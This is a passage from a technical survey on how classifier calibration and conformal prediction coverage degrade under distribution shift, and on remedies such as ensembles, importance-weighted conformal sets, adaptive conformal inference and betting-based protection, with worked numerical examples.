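| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.109 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.116 |

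Temperature scaling still helped on photographs, but less as the distortion grew. Ensembles did much better under strong distortion, probably because their networks' predictions differ more on strange images than on familiar ones. If one network gives a class 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their average is 0.5. Temperature scaling makes the same adjustment to a clean photograph as to a blurred one, so it cannot adapt in this way. Size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

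On ad clicks, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, with a median Brier score (summed over both outcomes) of 0.391 compared with 0.385. A possible reason is that the network went through its training data only once, so it may have been slightly underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and make the probabilities more extreme, but they need to be less extreme once the codes are scrambled. None of the methods did well. Always predicting the overall click rate of about 25% would have scored about 0.38, and the ensemble was only slightly better, at 0.366.

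In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network to sort messages into ten newsgroup topics, then gave it messages on ten other topics, so every available answer was wrong. Temperature scaling hardly raised the network's uncertainty on these messages. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about them than about messages on the original ten topics.

### Sentence pairs from unfamiliar sources

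Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models that were well calibrated on familiar data, then tested them on three unfamiliar collections. The inference pairs came from a wider range of genres, the paraphrases came from Twitter instead of Quora, and the continuation items were chosen to be hard for pretrained models. Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature on familiar data. The last column is for models trained with label smoothing, without temperature scaling.

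| Task and model | Accuracy, familiar → new | ECE on new data | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 90% → 74% | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 91% → 79% | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Paraphrase, BERT | 90% → 88% | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 91% → 87% | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| Continuation, BERT | 79% → 34% | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.057 |
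| Continuation, RoBERTa | 82% → 42% | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.021 |

Calibration can get much worse even when accuracy falls only a little. On Twitter paraphrases, accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points, but ECE more than tripled. BERT lost 16 points of accuracy on the new inference pairs, yet its ECE was lower there than on the Twitter paraphrases.

The pretrained models had low confidence on the hard continuation items. BERT's average confidence on them can't have been above 47%, since its accuracy was 34% and its ECE was 0.126. The smallest model without pretraining had a similar accuracy of 32%, but its ECE was 0.404.

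Temperature scaling did little on the two tasks with the largest errors because the temperatures fitted on familiar data were far from the best ones for the new data. For BERT on the continuation task, the fitted temperature was 0.99, which changes almost nothing, while the best temperature for the new data was 3.61. On the inference task, the two temperatures were close, at 1.20 and 1.41, and scaling halved BERT's ECE.

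Because label smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, it seems to fix calibration on the continuation items but raised ECE on familiar data. On the new inference pairs, it left RoBERTa worse calibrated than ordinary training did. How much it helps depends on how closely the drop in accuracy matches the confidence it removed.

### How often an old correction does harm

Pan and colleagues also report that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can do worse than a model's raw outputs when the calibration data differ from the test data. Pampari and Ermon trained classifiers on one image collection and tested them on another, for example training on photographs from an online shop and testing on webcam pictures. Across their 20 transfers between real collections, Platt scaling fitted on the first collection gave a higher ECE than no correction in 11 cases, and temperature scaling did so in 7. In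 one of the worst cases, a transfer from product photographs to artworks, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.098 to 0.306, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.038.

They ran a more controlled test on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, changing the ratio of the two classes from 1:4 to 4:1. At the new ratio, the uncorrected network had an ECE of 0.134. With scaling fitted at the old ratio, the ECE was 0.163 for Platt scaling and 0.124 for temperature scaling. Platt scaling fitted on labelled images at the new ratio reduced it to 0.037. They call this an input shift, but it is also a class-frequency shift, since each photograph has a fixed class and only the mix of photographs changed. By the formula above, the odds of one class should be multiplied by 16.

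### Larger pretraining and language models

Pretraining on more varied data reduces the damage but does not prevent it. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) report results for two versions of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI pretrained on pictures with accompanying text. One version was fine-tuned on ImageNet. The other was not fine-tuned, and classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "photo of an apple". After temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ECE was 0.012 for the fine-tuned version and 0.023 for the other. On three shifted collections, including one of sketches, ECE rose to between 0.040 and 0.101 for the fine-tuned version and between 0.040 and 0.051 for the other.

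Switching to a larger text classifier may not make predictions more reliable. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions than larger ones. It also cites evidence that classifiers that rely on keywords can be overconfident on unfamiliar text containing those keywords.

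It is harder to say which data are familiar to a language model that writes its answers, because pretraining covers so much. But training for calibrated confidence makes the training dataset more familiar than others. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence was far better calibrated on HotpotQA, its training task, than on six other datasets. It was still better calibrated on those six than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement carried over, but ECE on the training task is not a reliable estimate of ECE on other tasks.

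Suvarna and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested command-line agents. Each model was only 2 or 3 percentage points more overconfident on the harder benchmark than on the easier one, so subtracting the average overconfidence measured on the easier benchmark would have removed most of the overconfidence on the harder one. But the shift was mild, because both benchmarks contain the same sort of task.

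### The supposed trade-off between accuracy and reliability

Researchers sometimes describe accuracy and reliability as competing goals under distribution shift. This runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. On the scrambled ad data, the ensemble generally ranked clicks best, but dropout had the lower ECE. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a network that learns a distribution over its weights was the least accurate on clean digits but had the best Brier score under heavy shift. Accuracy and calibration need not conflict, though. A model that gave the exact probability of every label would be perfectly calibrated, and its top answers would be as accurate as possible. On strongly distorted photographs, the ensemble was both the most accurate and the best calibrated.

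Moreo cites a more direct report of a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In work on domain adaptation, a family of training methods that use unlabelled examples of the new data, both accuracy and ECE rose on the new data. The cause seems to be a lack of labels rather than any incompatibility between the two goals. Pampari and Ermon adapted a digit classifier from one collection of handwritten digits to another. Its ECE on the new digits was 0.196 with a temperature fitted on the old digits and 0.042 with one fitted on labelled new digits. Accuracy was the same in both cases because temperature scaling never changes the chosen class.

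Training methods can also aim for both accuracy and calibration. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, add a term to the training loss that favors high certainty on correct predictions and low certainty on wrong ones. They designed it to keep or improve accuracy, and they report better calibration on distorted images than earlier methods. Calibration alone is not enough for a perfect score on this term, because a calibrated model that assigns 0.7 confidence to a group of cases is equally certain about the 70% it gets right and the 30% it gets wrong.

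A separate claim, about accuracy rather than calibration, is that training for robustness can reduce accuracy on familiar data. In one task that Kumar and colleagues studied, models learned to recognize types of land cover from satellite measurements taken outside Africa and were then tested on new data from Africa. A standard model that also used local climate data was right 76.9% of the time in familiar regions and 55.7% of the time in Africa. A robust model that did not take climate data as an input was right 72.7% of the time in familiar regions and 60.4% of the time in Africa.

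The robust model was at least slightly more accurate than the standard one on 4 of the 12 familiar test sets. Across the nine familiar test sets with natural shifts, it was 1.9 points less accurate on average, but most of that gap came from ImageNet, where CLIP without fine-tuning was 13 points less accurate than the fine-tuned version. Without ImageNet, the average gap is about half a point.

The remaining claim, that recalibrating on familiar data can leave probabilities wrong on new data, has the strongest support. After temperature scaling, the standard models of Kumar and colleagues had an average ECE of 0.016 on familiar data and 0.113 on new data. The robust models averaged 0.023 and 0.068. Temperature scaling usually helped a little even on new data. For the standard land-cover model, it lowered ECE in Africa from 0.247 to 0.164. But it sometimes made calibration worse. In one collection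 of portraits, the familiar images showed people without hats and the new ones showed people with hats, and temperature scaling raised the standard model's ECE on the new images from 0.076 to 0.115. It had made the model more confident, which was appropriate for the familiar portraits but not for the new ones, which were harder to classify.

### Averaging a standard and a robust model

Kumar and colleagues asked whether one could keep the standard model's accuracy on familiar data and the robust model's accuracy on new data, without using any new data. Their method has three steps:

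1. Choose a temperature for the standard model so that its average confidence on held-out familiar data equals its accuracy there.
2. Do the same for the robust model.
3. Average the two models' corrected probabilities and choose the class with the highest average.

They tested it on 14 shifts, of which 11 were natural, such as new regions, new species within the same animal category, or photographs in place of sketches. The table gives average accuracy on these 11.

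| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of the two after calibration | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The combination was at least as accurate as the better of its two members on 8 of 9 familiar test sets and 10 of 11 new ones. On the other two, it closed more than 95% of the accuracy gap between the worse member and the better one.

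Some of this gain comes from averaging any two models. On six of the shifts, a pair of robust models reached 76.2% on new data, almost the same as the mixed pair's 76.5%. The mixed pair's advantage was larger on familiar data, where it reached 91.8%, compared with 89.7% for the two robust models.

Calibration helped mainly where one model's higher confidence would otherwise have dominated the average. Across all 14 shifts, calibrating the two models before averaging them raised accuracy on new data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Much of that gain came from a few datasets. When models trained on sketches were tested on photographs, calibration raised accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%, but on six other shifts, including land cover and portraits, it added between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Weighting the two models to maximize accuracy on familiar data gave only 72.1% on new data, because those weights usually favour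 the standard model.

### Why wrong probabilities can still weight models well

The theory behind the method starts from the best way to combine two opinions. Let $s$ and $r$ be the outputs of the standard and the robust model, and suppose that they are independent once the true label is known. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid s, r) \propto \frac{P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r)}{P(y)}.$$

If both models are calibrated and all classes are equally common, this amounts to adding their logits, and no other way of combining the two outputs has a lower error rate. In the experiments, Kumar and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which they found a bit more reliable on new data.

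Suppose that, for one case, the standard model has a logit of 2 for class A and the robust model has a logit of −1. The logits add up to 1, so the pair chooses A with a probability of 0.73. If a shift makes both models' evidence half as informative, the correct total is 0.5, or a probability of 0.62. The pair is then overconfident, but A is still the right choice, because halving both logits doesn't change the sign of their sum. Calibration on familiar data put the two models on the same scale, and an equal loss of reliability keeps them on it. Without calibration, the standard model's logits might be three times too large. If its logit were 6 instead of 2 and the robust model's were −3, the pair would choose A when it should choose B.

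Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination is at least as accurate as either model on new data if two conditions hold in addition to independence and calibration on familiar data. Class frequencies must stay the same, and the features that only the standard model relies on must either vanish from the new data or become less informative by the same factor as the robust model's features. Real models rarely meet these conditions exactly. In the land-cover example, the standard model was more confident in Africa than the robust model (72% against 66% on average) but less accurate (56% against 60%). The combination still reached 60.8% accuracy, but this is too close to the robust model's 60.4% to count as an improvement.

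### When the trade-off is real

The method does not match the more accurate model on new data when a feature's relationship to the label reverses. In one of the three artificial shifts, most waterbirds appear against water in the familiar photographs and against land in the new ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination's accuracy must then lie between those of its two members. In the experiments on such shifts, the standard models averaged about 61% on new data, the robust models 83% and the combinations about 75%.

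No way of combining the two outputs can avoid this. Suppose the bird's shape gives a logit of 1 for waterbird and the background gives −2. If the background means what it did in training, the total is −1 and "landbird" is the better answer, but if its meaning is reversed, the total is 3 and "waterbird" is better. A classifier that cannot tell which situation it is in must give the same answer in both, so it will do worse than it could in one of them. Accuracy on familiar data therefore trades off against accuracy on new data when a feature's meaning can reverse. When features only fade or disappear, the loss from robust training comes from the method, which discards information that a second model can restore.

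### Calibration, class frequencies and accuracy without new labels

People who use a classifier on new, unlabelled data often want to know whether its probabilities are still calibrated, how common each class now is, and how accurate the classifier is. Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect solution to any one of these problems would also solve the other two.

The average of a perfect calibrator's probabilities is the frequency of the positive class. The accuracy comes from calibrating two groups separately, the cases the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. The average probability in the first group is the share labelled correctly, and in the second group that share is 1 minus the average. Conversely, a perfect estimator of class frequencies can calibrate a model, because the frequency of the positive class among all cases with the same score is the calibrated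 probability for that score. An accuracy estimator can supply class frequencies, because the accuracy among cases labelled positive is the share that are actually positive.

With its outdated calibration, the two-score diagnostic model gives 0.9 to 180 of the 1,000 new patients and 0.1 to the other 820, for an average of 0.244. Someone who used this average to estimate how common the condition is would get 24% instead of 10%. In the land-cover example, someone who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated the standard model's accuracy by 16 points and picked that model over the better one.

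The equivalence also means that calibration on unlabelled data is no easier than the other two problems. A relation shift can change the labels while the inputs stay the same, so none of the three can be solved without an assumption about what changed. Moreo's proofs need estimators that are perfect on any subset of the data, and practical estimators are not. An estimator that is accurate for a whole population may be poor on 30 cases that share a score. Even so, when Moreo adapted established methods from each field to the other two, the adapted methods were often competitive with methods built for the task. These methods assume either an input shift or a class-frequency shift, so a user has to decide which shift is more plausible before choosing a method.

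## Keeping calibration and coverage when the data change

The Venn-ABERS and conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability. This requires that if we know the calibration examples and the new example, but not which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. After a distribution shift, some examples are more likely than others to be the new one, so neither proof applies.

A change in the spam rate breaks the calibration of the Venn predictor with a single calibration message. Suppose 30% of messages were spam when that message arrived, and 60% are spam now. The matching member of the pair is 1/2 whenever the two labels differ. The chance that only the new message is spam is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance that only the old one is spam is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. When the matching member is 1/2, the new message is spam 0.42/0.54 = 78% of the time, rather than the 50% that calibration requires.

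Conformal sets can lose most of their coverage when the data change. In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) calibrated sets for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. Coverage fell to 64% with APS, and to 38% with both RAPS and the simple score of 1 minus the probability. RAPS and the simple score produce smaller sets, which are more likely to miss the correct class after such a shift.

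When the data change, no method can restore calibration or coverage in general from unlabelled data alone, because the same inputs may now have different labels. Every remedy requires either an assumption about the shift or labels from the new data.

### Weighting by a known density ratio

In a pure input shift, some inputs become more common but each input keeps the same chance of each label. Let $w(x)$ be the density of input $x$ in the new data divided by its density in the old data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, count each calibration example $w(X_i)$ times instead of once. For a new input $x$, the cut-off is the smallest $q$ for which

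$$\sum_{i:\, S_i \le q} w(X_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(x)\Bigr),$$

where $S_i$ is the nonconformity score of calibration example $i$. If no $q$ is large enough, the set contains every label. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal cut-off.

Only one step of the proof changes. Given the $n+1$ examples without their order, the probability that any one of them is the new example is proportional to its weight. The new example's weighted rank then has the distribution that its ordinary rank had before, so coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$.

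In the conformal example, the ordinary cut-off at 90% coverage for the 19 news articles was 0.77. If opinion pieces rise from 20% of articles to 50%, the ratio of new share to old is 2.5 for opinion pieces and 0.625 for the rest. Only relative size matters, so we can use weights of 4 and 1. If four of the 19 are opinion pieces, with nonconformity scores of 0.33, 0.52, 0.77 and 0.93, the calibration weights add up to 31. For a new article that is not an opinion piece, the total is 32 and the cut-off must cover a weight of 28.8. The articles up to 0.77 have a weight of only 27, so the cut-off rises to 0.93. For a new opinion piece, the total is 35 and the required weight is 31.5, which is more than the calibration articles' 31, so its set must contain every label.

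Uneven weights waste data because a few examples determine the result. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which is about 12 for the 19 articles. If one example had nearly all the weight, it would be close to 1.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, resampling the test data so that they knew the exact ratio. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals had an average coverage of 82.2%, against a target of 90%. Weighting raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, as expected with a smaller effective sample.

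Outside such experiments, the ratio is rarely known. It can be estimated by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, which requires no new labels. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the input's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. But the guarantee assumes the true ratio, and an estimate can be poor.

For a class-frequency shift, the weights depend on the label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas. If a medical condition falls from 50% of patients to 10%, patients with the condition get a weight of 0.2 and the others get 1.8. Computing these weights requires knowing or estimating the new frequency. Neither kind of weighting corrects a relation shift in general.

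### Weighted Venn-ABERS prediction

The same weights work for Venn-ABERS prediction. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, run the two isotonic fits on weighted examples and prove that the output still contains a calibrated probability if the weights are correct. They believe this is the first such guarantee for Venn-ABERS predictors under distribution shift.

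In the address-book filter, the group of messages from unknown senders had nine messages, six of them spam, which gave a new message the pair (0.6, 0.7). Suppose four of the spam messages are of a type that has become twice as common relative to the others, so each gets a weight of 2. Spam then has 10 of the total weight of 13. A new message with a weight of 1 gets the pair (10/14, 11/14), or about (0.71, 0.79). A new message of the more common type gets (10/15, 12/15), or about (0.67, 0.80), which is wider because its unknown label counts double.

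Jonkers and Ziegel also allow for uncertain weights. The user supplies lower and upper limits for each weight, and the method outputs the widest range of probabilities that any weights within those limits could produce. If all the true weights lie within their limits with 95% probability, the range contains the calibrated probability at least 95% of the time. As before, the user can't tell which probability in the range is the calibrated one.

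### Limiting the loss from gradual change

Often nobody knows how the data have changed, only that recent examples resemble the new one more than old examples do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, for example $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ slightly below 1, so that older examples count less. The new example has a weight of 1. They prove that

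$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^{i})}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here $Z$ is the whole sequence of examples, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with example $i$ and the new example swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the swap doesn't change the distribution and 1 if one could always detect the swap. For independent examples, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped examples.

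Suppose the target coverage is 90%, there are 1,000 calibration examples, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each example. An example that is $k$ steps old then adds at most $0.0002k$, multiplied by its share of the total weight, to the loss of coverage. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 10 percentage points, so coverage is at least 80%. With $\rho = 0.99$, the bound is 2 points, so coverage is at least 88%, but the cut-off is less precise because the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 200. The new example's share of the total weight is about $1 - \rho$, so if $\rho$ is below about 0.9, that share exceeds 10% and the method must output every label.

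If the data are exchangeable, every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. Barber and colleagues point out that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues lacks this property because its weights depend on the data. The bound also has a tighter form that compares only the nonconformity scores, so a change in features that the model ignores does not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

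However, users can't work out the actual coverage from the bound, because measuring the distances would require knowing the new distribution, including the labels. The bound is more useful as a reason to give recent data more weight. On Australian electricity-use records, ordinary conformal intervals had coverage far below their 90% target for a long period, while the weighted method stayed close to it.

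### Using unlabelled questions from the new subject

Weighting is harder for language models because estimating a density ratio for raw text is impractical. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then train a classifier to distinguish questions on the new subject from those in the calibration set, and derive the weights from its odds. This requires a batch of questions on the new subject, but not their answers.

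Even with only 384 numbers, a new question can get such a large weight that its set contains every option. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives one cut-off for the whole batch. They prove that the new question's share of the total weight then lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$. With a 90% target, an effective sample size of 81 or more always gives a finite cut-off, and one below 9 never does.

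They tested 16 open models on MMLU questions with six options each. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gave 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had coverage well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. The new method raised every model's median coverage but made the prediction sets modestly larger. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest and changed little for pairs that had already reached 90%.

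Some of this gain may come simply from larger prediction sets. A large difference between subjects makes the weights uneven, which increases the new question's share of the weight and enlarges the sets even if the weights favour the wrong questions. The theoretical guarantee is 90% minus a weighted distance like the one in the bound of Barber and colleagues, and nobody can calculate that distance without the answers.

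### Using the model's confidence on new data

Yilmaz and Heckel adjust the cut-off by comparing the model's confidence on old and new images. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the top probability is below 0.3 for 10% of the new images but only 4% of the old ones. The method then recalibrates on the old labelled images with an error rate of 4%. It also makes a second estimate from the high end of the confidence range and uses whichever error rate is lower.

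This method closed much of the coverage gap on several shifted versions of ImageNet, and nearly all of it in some cases. The proof that it works covers only a simple model with two features and two classes. The method depends on confidence falling when the model becomes less reliable, so it can't help with a model that makes new mistakes as confidently as it gives right answers.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) examines a more direct idea, using the classifier's own answers as the labels for new images. If class frequencies stay the same and the images within each class change by a limited amount, coverage falls short of the target by at most the classifier's loss on old data plus a term that grows with the size of the shift.

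The bound does not make the basic version of this idea work. The nonconformity score is lowest for the class that the model ranks first, so with a cut-off fitted to the model's own answers, each prediction set contains only that class or is empty. Coverage therefore can't exceed the model's accuracy. With an 80% target, about 80% of the sets contain one label and the rest are empty, however severe the shift, so set size can't be used to detect it.

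Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the model's answer with a random label wherever the model is very uncertain. They use labelled old images to choose how uncertain the model must be before its answer is replaced. Random labels usually fit badly, which raises the cut-off and enlarges the sets. The table gives coverage and, in brackets, the average number of labels per set, for an 80% target. The last column shows what the results would have been with labelled new images.

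| Images | Noise strength | Old labels | Model's own answers | Partly random labels | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.0 | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |

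Using random labels nearly restored coverage on heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images. On mildly distorted CIFAR-100 images, it made the prediction sets almost three times as large as necessary, and on heavily distorted digits, it left them too small to reach the target coverage. A user without labels for the new data could not tell which of these cases applied.

### Using a small labelled sample

If a few hundred labels from the new population are available, ordinary conformal prediction can be calibrated on them. It then regains its full marginal guarantee for future cases from that population, even if the model was trained on very different data. Coverage can still be uneven, with sets that are too small for the unfamiliar cases and larger than necessary for the rest.

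Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) address this in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* by training a second model, called an audit model, to predict whether the old model is right. They train it on some of the new labels and use the rest as the calibration set. With two classes, the audit model's output replaces the old model's confidence. If the old model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.99 but the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this answer is right, the probabilities become 0.6 for "tumour" and 0.4 for the other class. Split conformal prediction then proceeds as usual.

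One test of the method used tissue images, 90% from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another hospital, with between 200 and 2,000 new labels. Every method reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal prediction had too little coverage on images where the old model was unreliable, and temperature scaling did not fix this. Retraining the model on the new labels gave overly large sets, with sizes that hardly differed between easy and hard images. The audited sets covered the unreliable cases better and were about as small on average as the ordinary ones. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the images had severely altered contrast.

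A second version of the method aims for 90% coverage separately among the cases that the old model is likely to get right and those it is likely to get wrong. Its guarantee for these true groups depends heavily on how well the audit model separates them. If a group makes up a share $g$ of all cases and the audit model puts a share $m$ of all cases in the wrong group, coverage in the group can fall short of the target by up to $(1+\alpha)\,m/g$. If hard cases make up 10% of the total, misplacing 2% of all cases lowers their guaranteed coverage from 90% to 68%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is difficult to train with very few labels.

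### Adjusting the error rate as outcomes arrive

In some applications, the true label arrives soon after each prediction. An electricity forecaster, for example, learns the next day whether the price rose. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to change the error rate at which they calculate the cut-off. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it did not. The update is

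$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it the same, and a success raises it by 0.001. One miss cancels nine successes, so the rate settles only when about one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ steps,

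$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The rate cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method outputs every label and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. Above 1, it outputs the empty set and always misses, so the rate falls. The average error rate therefore differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

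With a starting rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 points after 10,000. The result requires no assumption about the data and holds even if an opponent chooses each example to cause a miss.

The coverage guarantee applies to the average over the whole sequence, and coverage in any one period can be much worse. Suppose a sudden shift raises the error rate to 40%, and restoring 90% coverage requires lowering $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.01. At first $\alpha_t$ falls by an average of 0.003 per step, so the adjustment takes at least 30 steps and slows down as coverage recovers. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the sets erratic. At $\gamma = 0.1$, two misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero, and the next set contains every label.

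The guarantee also does not ensure that the sets are useful. A predictor that ignores the data and outputs every label with probability 90%, and the empty set otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

*Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) uses feedback to correct probabilities instead of sets. The method places imaginary bets against the model's forecasts. If the bets win money, the forecasts must be wrong in a way that the bets exploit, and the method moves its own forecast toward the one implied by the bets.

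Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.2 and a bettor gives it 0.4. The bettor's capital is multiplied by the bettor's probability for the actual outcome divided by the model's. If the event occurs, the capital doubles, since 0.4/0.2 = 2. Otherwise it is multiplied by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the model's 0.2 is right, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. Such a process is called a test martingale if it starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the forecasts are right, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a large capital is strong evidence against the model.

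The bettors use corrections of the form

$$\log\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = a + b \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is Platt scaling on the log-odds. With $a$ set to −1, 0 or 1 and $b$ to 0.5, 1 or 2, there are nine corrections, including one that changes nothing. The procedure is then:

1. Keep half of the capital on the model's own forecast permanently, and give the other half to the bettors, who start with no correction.
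2. Before each forecast, spread a small fraction of the bettors' capital evenly over the nine corrections, so that a correction that did badly in the past can recover when the data change. The method runs with fractions of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in parallel.
3. Output the average of the original forecast and all the corrected ones, weighted by their capital.
4. When the true label arrives, multiply each amount of capital by the probability that its forecast gave to that label, then rescale the total to 1.

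For example, suppose there is only one correction, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and it has half of the capital. It turns a forecast of 0.2 into 0.405, so the method outputs 0.302. If the event happens, the correction's share rises to 67%, and the method's output for the next forecast of 0.2 is 0.337. If the event does not happen, the share falls to 43% and that output is 0.287.

This protection can add at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the model's total log loss, however many forecasts are made, because half of the capital always follows the model. Vovk and colleagues also bound the method's loss relative to a forecaster who knew the best correction at each moment. If the best correction changes once in 35,211 forecasts, the extra loss is at most about 16 in total, or 0.0005 per forecast. These guarantees hold for any sequence of data, but they only limit log loss relative to other forecasts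 and do not ensure that the output is calibrated.

### Results of protected classification

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 45,211 calls that a Portuguese bank made between 2008 and 2013 to sell deposits. They trained a random forest on the first 10,000 calls, of which 3.5% led to a sale, and tested it on the rest, of which 14.0% did. They limited the forest's forecasts to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 because many were exactly 0 or 1.

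Protection lowered the average log loss from 0.47 to 0.26. The unprotected forest did worse than a constant forecast of 14%, which would have given 0.405. AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.898. A fixed increasing curve could not have changed the AUROC, but this correction varies over time, so it can rank a call from a successful period above one from a poor period. The method still gave good results when Vovk and colleagues shuffled the customer data among the calls, which made those data useless. Much of the gain must therefore come from tracking changes in the sales rate over time rather than from better use of the customer data.

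On a second dataset, the task was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. Protection reduced a random forest's error rate from 26% to 17%.

On a third dataset, the task was to tell which of three university buildings someone was in from the strength of wireless signals. A random forest made 556 errors without protection and 208 with it. A decision tree made 1,185 errors either way. The tree had given a probability of 1 to all its wrong answers and most of its right ones, so no correction based on the probability could separate the wrong answers from those right ones.

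These results assume that every true label arrives before the next forecast. When Vovk and colleagues supplied the outcome of only one bank call in a hundred, protection still helped, but much less.

### Detecting a shift with test martingales

Betting can also show when a model needs retraining. If the data are exchangeable, conformal p-values (with ties broken at random) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who makes money by predicting them has found evidence against exchangeability.

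*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) gives a separate test for each of two ways exchangeability can fail. One test compares each example only with earlier examples of the same label, so it detects changes in what the examples of a class look like, but not in how common the labels are. (Vovk calls the change it detects concept shift, a term that more often means a change in the label given the input.) The other test uses only the labels and detects changes in their frequencies. Multiplying the two tests' capitals gives a valid test of exchangeability.

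Vovk ran the tests on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, in their original order. The capital of the first test reached about $10^{10}$, growing mostly over the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The capital of the label test ended above $10^{18}$. Both values are overwhelming evidence, although Vovk notes that the betting rule used settings already known to work on these images.

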